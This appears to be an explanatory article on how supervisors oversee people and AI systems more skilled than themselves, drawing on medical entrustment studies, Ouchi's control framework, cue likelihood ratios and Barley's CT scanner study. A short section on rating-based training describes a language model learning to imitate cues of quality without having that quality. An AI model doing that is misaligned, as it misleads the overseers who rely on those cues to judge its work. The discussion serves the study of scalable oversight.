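# How supervisors oversee people and AI systems more skilled than they are

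## Supervising someone who is better at the work

A supervisor is responsible for other people's work and has the authority to assign, correct or stop it. In many trades, people become supervisors because they were good at the work themselves, but quite often the person being supervised is better at it. A hospital manager with a finance degree is responsible for surgeons. A senior radiologist signs reports on images from a scanner that arrived after their training and that a younger colleague knows far better. An airline captain returns from years of medical leave and takes charge of a first officer who has been flying regularly. The captain of one of the two airliners that collided at Detroit in 1990 had just returned from such a leave.

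The skill gap is the difference in ability at a task between a supervisor and the person or AI system they supervise. When the supervisor is less skilled, they cannot judge the work by redoing it, and often cannot judge it by watching either. They have to rely on indirect evidence: past results, a second expert's opinion, and how the person or system explains a decision.

People who use AI systems for skilled work are increasingly supervising systems more skilled than they are. AI safety researchers call methods for doing this "scalable oversight". *Supervising unreliable experts*, a blog post by yondonfu, treats the supervision of human experts and AI systems as one problem. Yondonfu argues that organisations already get sound work out of fallible experts through reporting lines, peer review and red-team exercises (in which colleagues attack a plan to find its weak points), and that supervisors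 learn enough of the trade along the way to ask better questions. This argument by analogy assumes that the signs managers use to judge human experts mean the same thing when an AI system produces them, which needs separate evidence.

### How rank and skill come apart

Supervisors tend to keep their rank, but their skill depends on particular tools and needs upkeep. Within months, new technology can leave them less skilled than the people they supervise. When CT scanners reached hospitals, some technologists understood the new images better than the radiologists who gave them orders. Time away from practice can have the same effect, but it is harder to notice. Seniors who return after a long illness or five years in administration may still be licensed, but their practised routines can fade, and they may not know which ones they have lost. A chief appointed from outside the trade is less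 skilled than the staff from the first day, but everybody can see the difference.

The effects of ageing are harder to isolate because so much else changes with age. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes several of these changes. A doctor's memory may decline, more time passes since their training, and standards change after it ends. Doctors also gain experience with patients, which can help or hurt, and some specialise and lose broader skills. These factors are so closely correlated that researchers can seldom separate their effects.

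The best-known figures come from *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017), which examined 736,537 hospital admissions of patients aged 65 or over between 2011 and 2014. The patients were treated by 18,854 hospitalists, general physicians who work almost entirely on the wards. Hospitalists work in scheduled shifts, so the day of admission largely decides which doctor a patient gets, which makes the assignment close to random. The study compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' diagnoses, other illnesses and income. Among patients of doctors under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days, compared with 11.1% for doctors in their forties, 11.3% for those in their fifties and 12.1% for those aged 60 and over. If age caused the whole difference, moving 77 patients from the oldest group of doctors to the youngest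 would prevent one death.

The link between a doctor's age and patient deaths was weaker among doctors who saw more patients. Among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, each extra decade of age was associated with 19% higher patients' odds of death. The increase was 6% in the middle band and 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among doctors with more than about 200 admissions. When Harvard Medical School announced the results, Tsugawa suggested that constant practice may preserve skill. But the causation could also run the other way, since doctors whose skills are slipping may choose, or come under pressure, to take fewer patients.

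Tsugawa and colleagues also thought the difference was just as likely to come from the doctors' generation as from ageing. Hospital medicine became a recognised specialty only in the 1990s, so many of the older doctors had started out in primary care, while the younger ones had trained for hospital work from the beginning. If that explains the difference, today's young hospitalists will not necessarily get worse as they age. In surgery, the meta-analysis *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* found patient mortality 14% higher with older surgeons than with middle-aged ones, but no statistically clear difference between older and young surgeons.

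This work compared doctors who were doing the same job and did not observe anyone supervising. It shows that more senior doctors can have modestly worse results, though not all do.

### Three ways to control work

How a supervisor can deal with a skill gap depends on what they still know. William Ouchi, an organisation theorist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed this idea for management in general in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). He started from a puzzle in the parts division of a large company. Its purchasing department had a staff of 22 and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. Its warehouses, which only had to store the items and send them out, needed about 1,400 people, including roughly 150 managers.

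The buyers could be few because they did not have to understand how anyone made a part. They asked three or four manufacturers for a price and chose one based on the prices and what they knew of each manufacturer's honesty and past performance. A warehouse foreman had no competing bids to compare, and instead walked the floor, watched the pickers and packers, asked why someone did a job a particular way, and checked each worker's output at the end of the day.

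Such cases led Ouchi to ask whether the supervisor understands the steps that turn effort into a good result, and whether anyone can measure that result. In a factory that makes tin cans, the steps are fully known, so a manager who sees every machine and worker following them knows that proper cans are coming out without looking at one. Supervising by watching how people work therefore demands the most knowledge of the trade, because the supervisor must know which actions lead to good work and recognise any departure from them.

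Supervisors need less expertise to measure results. Ouchi's example is a fashion boutique, where nobody can write down the rules that make a buyer successful. The owner can still track sales, profit margins, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses. An owner with no eye for clothes can supervise a gifted buyer this way if the numbers arrive in time and measure what matters.

A corporate research laboratory cannot supervise its scientists by rules or by results, because no set of rules leads to a discovery and decades may pass before anyone can tell what a discovery was worth. Such organisations rely instead on choosing and socialising people. They recruit people with long professional schooling and maintain rituals that reward the right attitudes, such as hard questioning in seminars and publication in learned journals. Hospitals do the same with doctors and nurses, relying on their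 certificates as evidence of integrity as well as technical skill. The supervisor does not need to understand the work, but does need to know whom to admit and whether they share the organisation's aims. The method is slow and works poorly when turnover is high or membership is mixed.

A skill gap most weakens supervision that relies on watching the work. A hospital manager can stand in the operating theatre all day and learn little about the surgery. Measuring results works better, unless a single failure would be unacceptable. The Apollo moon programme, one of Ouchi's examples, had a perfectly clear measure of success, which was whether the capsule came back. Its managers still had hundreds of ground controllers follow every step, because they could not wait for the outcome to reveal a mistake. They could do this only because they understood the steps. A supervisor who faces the same stakes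 without that understanding has to rely on trust, and Ouchi considers poor measurement tolerable only when the two sides' aims hardly differ.

### What a cue is worth

This kind of trust has to rest on cues. A cue is anything a supervisor can observe without doing the task and uses to judge whether to trust the work, such as reputation, a neat report, a prompt answer or a steady voice. Probability theory gives a simple way to measure how useful a cue is.

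Take an invented case. The owner of a translation agency does not read Finnish. From clients' complaints and paid second opinions, the owner knows that 80 of every 100 Finnish translations are good. That share, before any cue comes into it, is the base rate; as odds it is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Some translators hand in a glossary of the terms they settled on. A glossary comes with 60% of the good translations and 20% of the bad ones, so it appears three times as often with good work as with bad. That number, 3, is the likelihood ratio of the cue, and the rule for using it is:

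posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A glossary raises the odds that a translation is good from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of the 80 good translations, 48 have a glossary, and 4 of the 20 bad ones do, so 48 of the 52 translations with a glossary are good. A glossary is missing from 40% of good translations and 80% of bad ones, a ratio of one half, so its absence lowers the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%.

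The base rate matters as much as the cue. If only 20 translations in 100 were good, the same glossary would raise the odds from 1 to 4 to just 3 to 4, and the translation would still more likely be bad than good. The likelihood ratio can also change. If translators learn that the owner likes glossaries and all begin to attach one, good and bad work will carry the cue equally often. The ratio then falls to 1 and the owner is back at 80%, even though the glossaries may look exactly as they did before.

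A supervisor can multiply the ratios of several cues only if the cues occur independently among good pieces of work and also among bad ones. If a glossary and a tidy layout both come from a habit of neatness, counting them separately overstates the evidence. The ratios are also hard to estimate, because somebody has to establish whether the work was good in a fair number of past cases. The agency owner paid second translators to do this. Without such a check, a supervisor has only an impression of what good work tends to look like.

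### Language models and training on ratings

A language model is an AI system that produces text. Developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous collection of writing. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the numbers to make the actual next one more probable. The resulting model continues text plausibly but may still answer questions poorly.

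Developers therefore train the language model further, often on human ratings. In the standard version, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. For some tasks they can replace the rater with an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it passes its tests.

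Training a model on ratings strengthens whatever raters approved of, whether or not accuracy improves. Raters who can tell right answers from wrong ones will mostly reward right answers, but those who can't have to rely on cues. The model may then learn to imitate a cue without having the quality it normally indicates, even if neither the model nor its developers intend to deceive anyone.

Many models now work as agents. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes a basic model, which turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards, from an agent, which places the model in a continuing loop with a memory, a goal and tools it can act with. Agents are even harder to supervise because they act between human checks, and by the time someone notices a problem, the decisions that led to it may be long past.

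An AI system's supervisor may also be less skilled than the system. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented a system that diagnoses step by step, choosing what to ask the patient and which tests to order. On 304 very hard published cases, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who had textbooks and the internet. A physician who consults such a system and signs the diagnosis is formally in charge of it, even though it is right more than twice as often on cases like these.

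The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage. Park Jeong-min (2026), in *의사보다 낫네*, a report for the Korean site iNews24, relayed TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that they did not establish what would happen to patients. But the system also led on more ordinary emergency cases, by 80% to 47%. In April, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported on a separate study from Harvard and a Boston hospital that included actual emergency patients, in which an AI model matched and often outperformed doctors.

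### Which way the gap runs in the evidence

Research on supervision is plentiful in medicine and aviation, but most of it covers supervisors who know more than their juniors, such as a consultant with a trainee or an experienced captain with a newer first officer. The findings may not hold when the supervisor is the less skilled one.

A consultant who watches a trainee pause before a procedure knows whether the patient's anatomy is difficult, and so whether the pause shows good judgement or ignorance, but a hospital manager watching the same pause cannot tell. If a study finds that pauses help supervisors judge trainees, the result therefore depends partly on the consultant's own knowledge. For anyone without that knowledge, the likelihood ratio of a pause could be close to 1, which would make it almost useless as evidence. Findings generalise better to supervisors without expertise when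 the cue takes no expertise to read, such as a count of past complications, or when the researchers checked the work against an outcome that did not depend on the supervisor's opinion.

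## How doctors decide how much work to hand over

Residents are doctors in specialist training who treat patients while a more senior doctor remains responsible. For each task, the senior doctor decides whether to stay in the room, wait outside for a report, or let the resident work alone and read the notes later. Researchers in medical education call this decision entrustment. In almost all of their studies, the supervisors are more skilled than the trainees, but even they cannot watch all of the work, and they rely heavily on cues.

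In *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues (2017) described the decision as a sequence. They took their definition of trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, from the organisational psychologist Roger Mayer and his colleagues. Supervisors first form a level of trust in the trainee, which depends on how they judge the trainee's ability, intentions and principles and on how readily they trust people in general. They then weigh that trust against the risk of the task. For example, a supervisor may let a medical student take the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough and report back. If the next patient is a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, the supervisor may want to sit in, even though the student's ability hasn't changed.

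An observer therefore cannot tell how much supervisors trust a trainee just from the work they let the trainee do. A supervisor may give an urgent task to an inexperienced trainee because no one else is around, or hold back a good trainee because an earlier decision ended badly.

Supervisors make most decisions about how much work to hand over on the spot, and they can reverse a mistaken one within minutes. The time of day, the staffing and the urgency of the case all play a part. Formal decisions come later, for example at the end of training, when a programme certifies that a doctor may do a certain kind of work with permanently less supervision. A mistake at that stage affects every later patient the doctor treats. Many programmes now divide a specialty into units of work, such as taking a history, and decide for each trainee which of five levels of supervision applies. In *The ingredients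 of a rich entrustment decision* (2020), ten Cate and Chen argue that formal decisions have lasting consequences and so need enough good information about the trainee, including qualities beyond knowledge and skill.

### Before the supervisor knows the trainee

Supervisors differ widely in how much they trust new trainees at the start. For *Factors influencing novice supervisors’ trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 family doctors in Saudi Arabia who had supervised for less than five years. They described starting with close supervision and little trust, whatever the trainee's academic record. One never left newcomers alone, even senior ones, until their performance had reached a certain level. The supervisors were legally responsible for what trainees did, and one said that "it is my name and my career at stake".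 Trainees moved to another centre after three months, and the next supervisor treated them as new again.

In *Supervisors' approaches to the early entrustment of clinical tasks*, de Jonge, Govaerts and colleagues found general practitioners in the Netherlands who handed over work much sooner. They observed four pairs of GP and first-year trainee for 56 hours, starting in the first or second week of training, and then interviewed the GPs. Within a few days, all four trainees were seeing some patients on their own, mainly for minor ailments, common problems and simple home visits. The GPs had interviewed applicants and read their letters and CVs, but had not seen any test scores or clinical grades.

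The four GPs still differed in how they supervised. One discussed every task with the trainee and gave consent to each. Another checked a new trainee the first time and, if the trainee had done what they agreed, trusted them to keep doing so. Good experiences with earlier trainees made the GPs readier to trust the current one, and bad experiences made them more watchful. It makes sense to use earlier trainees as a base rate when nothing else is known, but a GP who takes one trainee a year has very few cases to estimate it from. The GP who discussed every task had supervised only two trainees before.

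Both studies were small and relied on volunteers. The contrast between them may be due as much to working conditions as to the people. The Dutch GPs had one trainee each for a full year, while the Saudi supervisors had several at a time for a few months in crowded clinics.

### What supervisors look for

When supervisors have not seen a trainee work, they rely on indirect evidence. Cianciolo and Kegg (2013), in *Behavioral Specification of the Entrustment Process*, list the usual kinds: how the trainee presents a case, colleagues' opinions, the trainee's self-ratings and years of training. Supervisors seldom use formal assessments systematically, and they rarely base their feedback on watching the trainee perform.

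Much of the later research builds on *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2008). The researchers observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours, interviewed 65 people briefly and held 36 longer interviews built around video scenes. They concluded that supervisors consider four things when deciding whether trainees can work independently: their knowledge and skill, awareness of their own limits, truthfulness and conscientiousness. They also found that supervisors used the way trainees talked to judge whether to trust them.

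Only the first of these four dimensions is about medical ability. The others largely determine whether the supervisor hears about problems. A supervisor can oversee trainees of middling ability from a distance if the trainees know their limits, report honestly and finish what they start, but more talented trainees who hide their mistakes need someone in the room with them.

Ten Cate and Chen later combined 13 publications from ten studies, most of them based on interviews. All ten included supervising clinicians, and half also included residents. Ten Cate and Chen broadened Kennedy's four dimensions and added a fifth, agency.

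| Quality in ten Cate and Chen | Dimension in Kennedy and colleagues | What supervisors look for |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Knowledge and skill | Handles the task in different patients and settings; sees the wider situation |
| Humility | Discernment of limitations | Knows when to ask for help and does so; accepts feedback |
| Integrity | Truthfulness | Withholds nothing, admits errors, puts the patient first |
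| Reliability | Conscientiousness | Thorough, consistent, follows through |
| Agency | No equivalent | Offers a plan, anticipates problems, volunteers information |

The two lists are less independent than they may appear in the table. Ten Cate and Chen chose the studies they considered most useful, including Kennedy's, and her four dimensions influenced how they organised their own themes. Ten Cate had also worked on some of the studies. A more serious limitation is that this research recorded what supervisors value, not whether trainees who show these qualities make fewer mistakes, so it does not provide a likelihood ratio for any of the qualities.

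Early in a supervisor's relationship with a trainee, humility seems to matter most, at least in general practice. The Dutch GPs cared more about whether trainees knew their limits and asked for help in time than about how well they did any particular task. When one trainee could not take a complete history and asked for help, her supervisor counted the request in her favour. The GPs could give such trainees work that might be beyond them, because they expected them to ask for help. A clinician in Kennedy's study gave the same reason for trusting a trainee: "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks".

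This may not hold in every specialty. De Jonge and colleagues cite research suggesting that in surgery, how well a trainee performs the procedure may decide how much work they are given, and that supervisors in obstetrics and gynaecology hardly consider general qualities. One possible reason is that a trainee in general practice can usually leave the room and come back with the supervisor, whereas an operation may not allow time for that.

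A request for help can also count against a trainee. One of the Saudi supervisors described starting to doubt a fourth-year resident who asked a question about treatment that a second-year should have been able to answer. Because asking for help can show either good judgement or a gap in basic knowledge, the supervisor has to know what a resident at that stage should know. Other warning signs were overconfidence, poor reasoning and failure to see that a case was serious.

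### Questions, tasks and checks

Supervisors also seek evidence of a trainee's competence by asking questions. After seeing a patient, a trainee usually presents the history, the findings and a plan to the supervisor, who asks about the case. *Questioning Competence* (2007) is based on 26 such presentations, observed and recorded in emergency medicine, and sorts the supervisors' questions by purpose. Clarifying questions, such as when the pain began, helped supervisors understand the case. Probing questions, such as why the trainee preferred one drug to another, tested the trainee's understanding. Challenging questions disputed something the trainee had taken for granted. The study found that supervisors assessed competence mainly through challenging questions and through probing questions about the case.

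Anyone can ask a clarifying question and notice when the trainee has no answer. They can also ask what else the illness might be, but they need medical knowledge to judge whether the reply is good or just sounds fluent. Questioning is therefore a much better test when the supervisor is more skilled than the trainee, as was true in all 26 of these presentations.

The answers and the risk determine which task the trainee gets. The Saudi supervisors handed over routine, frequent tasks first. One trusted trainees to examine newborns, a job with many steps, because the clinic might see seven in a week and the trainees soon had plenty of practice. Another did the first ultrasound scan while the resident watched, had the resident do the second, and trusted the resident with the third. The Dutch GPs also set limits in advance by telling trainees when they had to ask for supervision, such as in any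 emergency, and giving them guidelines for ordering tests and referring patients.

Afterwards the GPs checked the trainee's work by reading patient records at random, asking practice staff and patients about the trainee, and talking through the day's consultations. Sometimes they discussed only the cases that the trainee raised, which saves time but misses any mistake the trainee has not noticed. Reading records at random can catch such mistakes if the supervisor can recognise a wrong treatment from the notes. Patients' comments are easier for a non-expert to collect, but patients may know only whether they felt well treated. One GP followed up such comments mainly when they recurred.

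### When a handover sounds right

Supervisors rarely find out how often their impressions are correct. Moore, Bain-Donohue and colleagues (2021), in *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it*, measured this for handovers, in which someone who has assessed a patient describes the case to a colleague. Twenty-five medical students on long placements in rural Australia gave handovers to 42 supervisors, mostly in emergency departments and general practices. After listening, the supervisors rated from 0 to 3 how confident they were that they had an accurate picture of the patient. They then saw the patient and rated, on the same scale, how closely the patient's condition matched that picture.

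The first rating measured the supervisor's own confidence, so a student who sounded nervous but gave a coherent account could still get the top mark.

The researchers had complete ratings for 114 handovers. In 90 of them, accuracy got the top mark, so the base rate was 79%.

| Supervisor's confidence | Fully accurate | Less accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top mark | 63 | 4 | 67 |
| Lower mark | 27 | 20 | 47 |
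| Total | 90 | 24 | 114 |

When the supervisor was fully confident, the handover was accurate in 63 of 67 cases, or 94%. The likelihood ratio comes from comparing the two columns. Supervisors were fully confident in 63 of the 90 accurate handovers, which is 70%, and in 4 of the 24 less accurate ones, which is about 17%:

likelihood ratio = (63/90) ÷ (4/24) = 4.2

The odds before any cue were 90 to 24, or 3.75 to 1. Multiplying them by 4.2 gives 15.75 to 1, which is the same 94%. So full confidence reduced the chance of a less accurate handover from 21% to 6%.

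Supervisors' doubts were less informative. Of the 47 handovers they gave a lower mark, 27 were still fully accurate, so supervisors who rejected every handover they doubted would have been wrong more often than right. The likelihood ratio for a lower mark is (27/90) ÷ (20/24), or 0.36, which lowers the probability of an accurate handover from 79% to 57%.

The supervisors also filled in an 18-point checklist, on which a student scored lower the more the supervisor had to question them. Moore and colleagues preferred the confidence rating because it correlated more strongly with accuracy overall (0.585 against 0.419, where 1 is a perfect correlation). High scores on the two measures were almost equally good signs of an accurate handover. Of the 71 handovers with 17 or 18 points on the checklist, 66 were accurate, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Low checklist scores were a clearer warning of problems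 than low confidence ratings. Only 3 of the 14 handovers with 14 points or fewer were fully accurate, so when a supervisor had to question a student heavily, there was usually something wrong with the handover.

Moore and colleagues concluded that clinicians can usually trust their gut feeling about a handover. The data support this for supervisors and students like these, but the figure of 4.2 is imprecise because it depends on just four handovers that inspired full confidence but were less accurate. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 1.7 to 10, and the true uncertainty is larger because each student gave several handovers. Of the 24 less accurate handovers, 23 missed the top mark by only one point, and supervisors considered 11 of those fully safe. The study therefore contains almost no badly wrong handovers, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

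The same supervisor gave both ratings. Someone who has just declared full confidence in an account may be inclined to find that the patient fits it, which would inflate the ratio. An independent doctor who had not heard the handover would have provided a stricter test. Most of the supervisors also already knew the student, so some of their confidence probably came from months of working together. A supervisor hearing the same words from a stranger might do worse. The researchers had planned to compare handovers from early and late in the placement, but the pandemic prevented it.

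These supervisors were practising clinicians, so when they listened to students they could notice that a symptom did not fit the diagnosis or that the student had left out an obvious test. The study gives no likelihood ratio for listeners without that knowledge.

### How the supervisor's own skill affects the rating

Supervisors differ in skill, and this affects how they rate trainees. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) studied 43 internal medicine faculty from 12 institutions. Each doctor saw eight standardised patients, who are trained to present a case the same way every time and who scored the doctor's history-taking, physical examination and counselling. The doctors then watched scripted videos of residents in four scenarios and rated them on the mini-CEX, a short form for assessing a trainee's work with a patient.

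Doctors who took better histories themselves gave the residents lower ratings for interviewing, with a correlation of −0.49. The journal paper, *What drives faculty ratings of residents' clinical skills* (2010), covered 44 doctors and reported a correlation of −0.55, so the doctors' own skill was associated with about 30% of the variation in their ratings (0.55 squared). All the doctors saw the same scripted performances, so the residents could not have caused the difference. The doctors' experience was not associated with their ratings.

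The result shows a difference in strictness, and stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. A plausible explanation is that doctors who always ask a certain question notice when a resident leaves it out, while doctors who tend to forget it do not. If so, the less skilled doctors rated residents too generously.

*The Utility of the Mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX) in the Emergency Department*, a review of research on the same form, describes two similar findings. Junior faculty rated trainees higher than senior faculty did in one study, and residents rated medical students higher than faculty did in another. The reviewers suggest that the raters' own skills may explain this. But junior and senior raters also differ in other ways, and Kogan's doctors did not become stricter with experience. Years of service are a poor substitute for measuring skill directly, both in supervisors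 and in the doctors they supervise.

All of these raters were senior to the people they rated, and the studies did not test what happens when the trainee is the better clinician. If the pattern extends to supervisors who are less skilled than their trainees, those supervisors will miss even more omissions and give high marks to good and bad work alike. The likelihood ratio of a high mark would then move towards 1.

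### How these decisions go wrong

Some supervisors hand over work without trusting the person who does it, which several of the Saudi doctors called "fake trust". When too many patients were waiting, they let trainees work alone despite doubts about whether they were ready, and they disliked doing it. This looks just like real entrustment from the outside, but one way to recognise it is to compare the trainee's independence with the workload. If trainees work alone on busy days and under close supervision on quiet ones, their independence depends on how many patients are waiting.

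Supervisors can also keep control for too long. Cianciolo and Kegg give an invented example of an emergency physician supervising a second-year orthopaedics resident for the first time. Colleagues find the resident professional but doubt that she can manage undiagnosed patients, and the physician has regretted trusting residents from other specialties before. Close supervision is reasonable at first, but the physician does not loosen control as the resident improves over the rotation. The resident stops trying to impress and does just enough to pass, and the physician gets a reputation for being biased against outsiders.

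In that example, the physician did not adjust the supervision as the work changed. This kind of mistake is often hard to notice, because a resident who never makes a decision cannot show that she makes good ones. The physician might even come to see her lack of effort as proof that the caution was right. Graded tasks, like the three ultrasound scans, avoid this by letting the trainee produce new evidence of her ability at limited risk.

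Supervisors who rely on trainees to ask for help may mistake silence for a lack of problems, but trainees know that others judge them by what they ask. *Preserving Professional Credibility*, which probably draws on the same fieldwork as Kennedy's 2008 study, describes how trainees in three Canadian hospitals managed their requests. They believed that asking too often or inappropriately damaged their credibility, so they saved up questions for a good moment, prepared a plan before asking, argued for the importance of the request and chose carefully whom to approach.

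Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2021), in *An act of performance*, heard similar accounts from 18 residents in Amsterdam. Some residents were reluctant to use the word "help" or said they never asked for any, so the interviewer began by talking about "checking" and "consulting". Residents put safe care first, but they also considered how a question would affect their assessment. Junior residents wanted reassurance about their decisions, while senior ones worried about seeming indecisive. One described adapting like a chameleon to what people expected, and admitted to "acting a little bit". This weakens the cue that the Dutch GPs valued most, because a request for help reflects not only what the trainee doesn't know but also what the trainee thinks the supervisor wants to see.

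In 2025 the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, asked for the first time in its national training survey about escalation, meaning passing a worrying case up to the supervising doctor. The GMC (2025) reported that 21% of trainees had hesitated to do this at least once in the previous 12 months, rising to nearly a third in specialties such as surgery and emergency medicine. The overall share was the same a year later (GMC, 2026). A trainee who has not called the supervisor may therefore still be worried about a patient. Some who hesitated may have called anyway, and the figures do not show how many patients came to harm.

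Supervisors can make a trainee's silence more informative by making it easier to ask for help. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of earlier research, found that trainees ask more readily when supervisors are approachable and have made clear when to call, and less readily when a supervisor has complained about an earlier call. One of the Dutch GPs told trainees at the start that there were no stupid questions. Later, when behind schedule, the same GP asked whether they still felt comfortable coming in for the sixth time that day.

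Trainees also judge whether the supervisor is worth asking. *With a grain of salt* (Sturman, Jorm and Parker, 2020), a focus group study of Australian general practice trainees, identified the supervisor's credibility as one influence on whether trainees sought help during a consultation. A supervisor who knows less than the trainee may therefore get fewer questions, regardless of how well the work is going.

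## What seniors do when a junior holds the newer skill

Radiologists at two Massachusetts hospitals had to decide how far to rely on their staff after computed tomography (CT) scanners arrived. These scanners combine X-ray measurements from many angles into images of slices through the body. Stephen Barley, an organisation researcher, shadowed the radiologists and the technologists, who operate the machines, before the scanners were in use and for almost nine months afterwards. He published the study in 1986, and a book on strategy research reprinted it as *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (2007).

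The two departments had identical scanners but ended up dividing the work differently. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells Barley's observations in detail and uses a simulation to explain the difference.

With older X-ray machines, technologists and doctors could do their own jobs without understanding each other's. A complete set of arm X-rays was four images in fixed positions, so technologists could take them without knowing how to read them. Which CT images were useful depended on what the doctor needed to see, so whoever ran the scanner had to know something about diagnosis.

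### Two departments with the same scanner

The hospital that Barley called Suburban hired a radiologist and two technologists who had already worked with CT, and transferred in two more technologists who had not. For the first three weeks, the radiologist was at least as skilled as the technologists. The technologists explained what they had done without being asked, and checked in advance what he would want. He told them which scans he preferred and often gave the reason, which led to long conversations about how disease appears in an image. As they proved competent, he left more decisions to them.

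In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through the unit. They knew far more medicine than the technologists and still had authority over them, but at first they knew less about the scanner and even its images. Barley repeatedly saw technologists respond to a radiologist's irrelevant question or faulty suggestion by supplying the right information indirectly, because correcting the radiologist openly would have given offence. He called this clandestine teaching.

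When a radiologist asked a technologist whether a scan showed disease and the technologist interpreted it, the role reversal made both uneasy, much as inverted authority can in a cockpit. After one such incident, a technologist said nervously, "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job." Radiologists also blamed technologists for problems the equipment had caused. Someone who cannot run a machine will find it hard to tell a fault in it from an operator's mistake.

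The technologists came to think that the radiologists knew less than they should. The radiologists, afraid of making a serious error and unused to looking ignorant, became hostile. Eventually they withdrew to their office and saw only the finished scans, while the technologists ran the scanner and made the routine decisions themselves.

At the other hospital, Urban, the seniors initially held the newer skill. Two radiologists who knew CT supervised eight technologists who had never used a body scanner. The radiologists seldom gave reasons for their orders, contradicted earlier ones and took over the controls. The technologists kept asking what to do next, which Barley called direction seeking. They did this partly because they lacked the knowledge and partly because the orders seemed too arbitrary to predict. The radiologists thought the technologists were not trying to learn, and tightened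 their control.

After four weeks, the radiologists decided to stay in their office to make the technologists more independent. But the technologists had seen no method in the radiologists' orders that they could apply alone, so they kept coming to the office with questions. The radiologists answered with irritation and derision, and two weeks later they returned to the scanner and took charge again.

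On day 105, Urban transferred the four technologists whom the radiologists considered least competent, and radiologists new to CT began rotating in. All four remaining technologists had CT experience, but only two of the six radiologists did. The newcomers were in much the same position as the radiologists at Suburban, but they stayed by the scanner and asked for help. Barley called it technical consultation when a radiologist asked a technologist for direction, and mutual execution when both asked for and gave direction. The technologists began to make a substantial share of the operating decisions, and the radiologists kept more of their traditional authority than those at Suburban did.

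Black and colleagues think the difference came from what the technologists had learned before the newcomers arrived. Suburban's first radiologist had taught the technologists something about diagnosis, so his successors risked looking ignorant in their own profession. Urban's radiologists seldom explained their orders, so the technologists there had learned little about diagnosis. Newcomers at Urban could ask them how to run a scan and still be the experts on disease.

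The study covered only two departments, so other explanations are possible. Urban removed half of its technologists on the same day, and those who stayed had spent 15 weeks deferring to doctors. Barley also did not record how accurate the diagnoses were, so the study cannot show which hospital served patients better.

### A simulation of who gets to learn

Black and colleagues turned this explanation into equations to check whether it could produce what Barley saw. They scored each group's operating knowledge from 0 to 1 as the share of scanning procedures it could carry out. The doctors' knowledge, D, started at 0.5 in both hospitals, while the technologists' knowledge, T, started at 0.3 at Suburban and 0.1 at Urban.

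The next rule decides who performs which procedure. Technologists perform every procedure they know, even if the doctors know it too, and doctors perform those that only they know. The groups divide the procedures that nobody knows yet, and the more skilled group gets more of them. If F is the doctors' share of these unfamiliar procedures, then:

technologists' share of decisions = T + (1 − F)(1 − D)(1 − T)

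At Urban, the technologists started with the 10% of procedures they knew. The doctors knew half of all the procedures and did the 45% that only they knew. Nobody knew the remaining 45%, and most of it went to the doctors because they knew five times as much as the technologists.

A group learns by making decisions it has not yet mastered. In the model, the speed of learning is the group's share of decisions minus its current knowledge, divided by a fixed learning time. Groups that get new procedures to try therefore become more skilled, and as a result they get more to try. The simulated technologists at Urban got very few and hardly improved. Those at Suburban started closer to the doctors in skill and eventually did most of the scanning.

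These rules could not explain why Suburban's doctors left the room, so Black and colleagues added diagnostic knowledge to their model. They defined the threat of role reversal as the share of diagnostic knowledge that technologists have and doctors lack. In the model, doctors spend less time at the scanner as this threat rises, and the effect is so steep that a few reversals drive them away. Both groups learn about diagnosis only while a doctor is present, so doctors who leave to avoid embarrassment stop learning about the images, and the threat remains.

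Black and colleagues then lowered the doctors' knowledge in their model on the day the inexperienced radiologists arrived, which was day 21 at Suburban and day 105 at Urban. The same equations produced withdrawal at Suburban and cooperation at Urban.

Finally, they varied how much each group knew at the start. The table shows the results after nine simulated months. Each figure combines the doctors' diagnostic knowledge and the technologists' operating knowledge, as a percentage of the maximum.

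| Doctors' CT expertise at the start | Technologists start low | Technologists start medium | Technologists start high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| Medium | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| High | 55% | 81% | 96% |

Departments did best when both groups started at a similar level, even a low one. Two groups of beginners reached 99%, while beginner doctors with highly experienced technologists reached only 75%, even though the technologists' own skill counts towards the total. Black and colleagues concluded that hospitals benefit fastest from a new technology when the two groups have similar expertise. A hospital that cannot hire balanced staff could train them together. Black and colleagues note that in less invasive surgery, extensive simulated training for whole teams of doctors, nurses and technicians had helped most.

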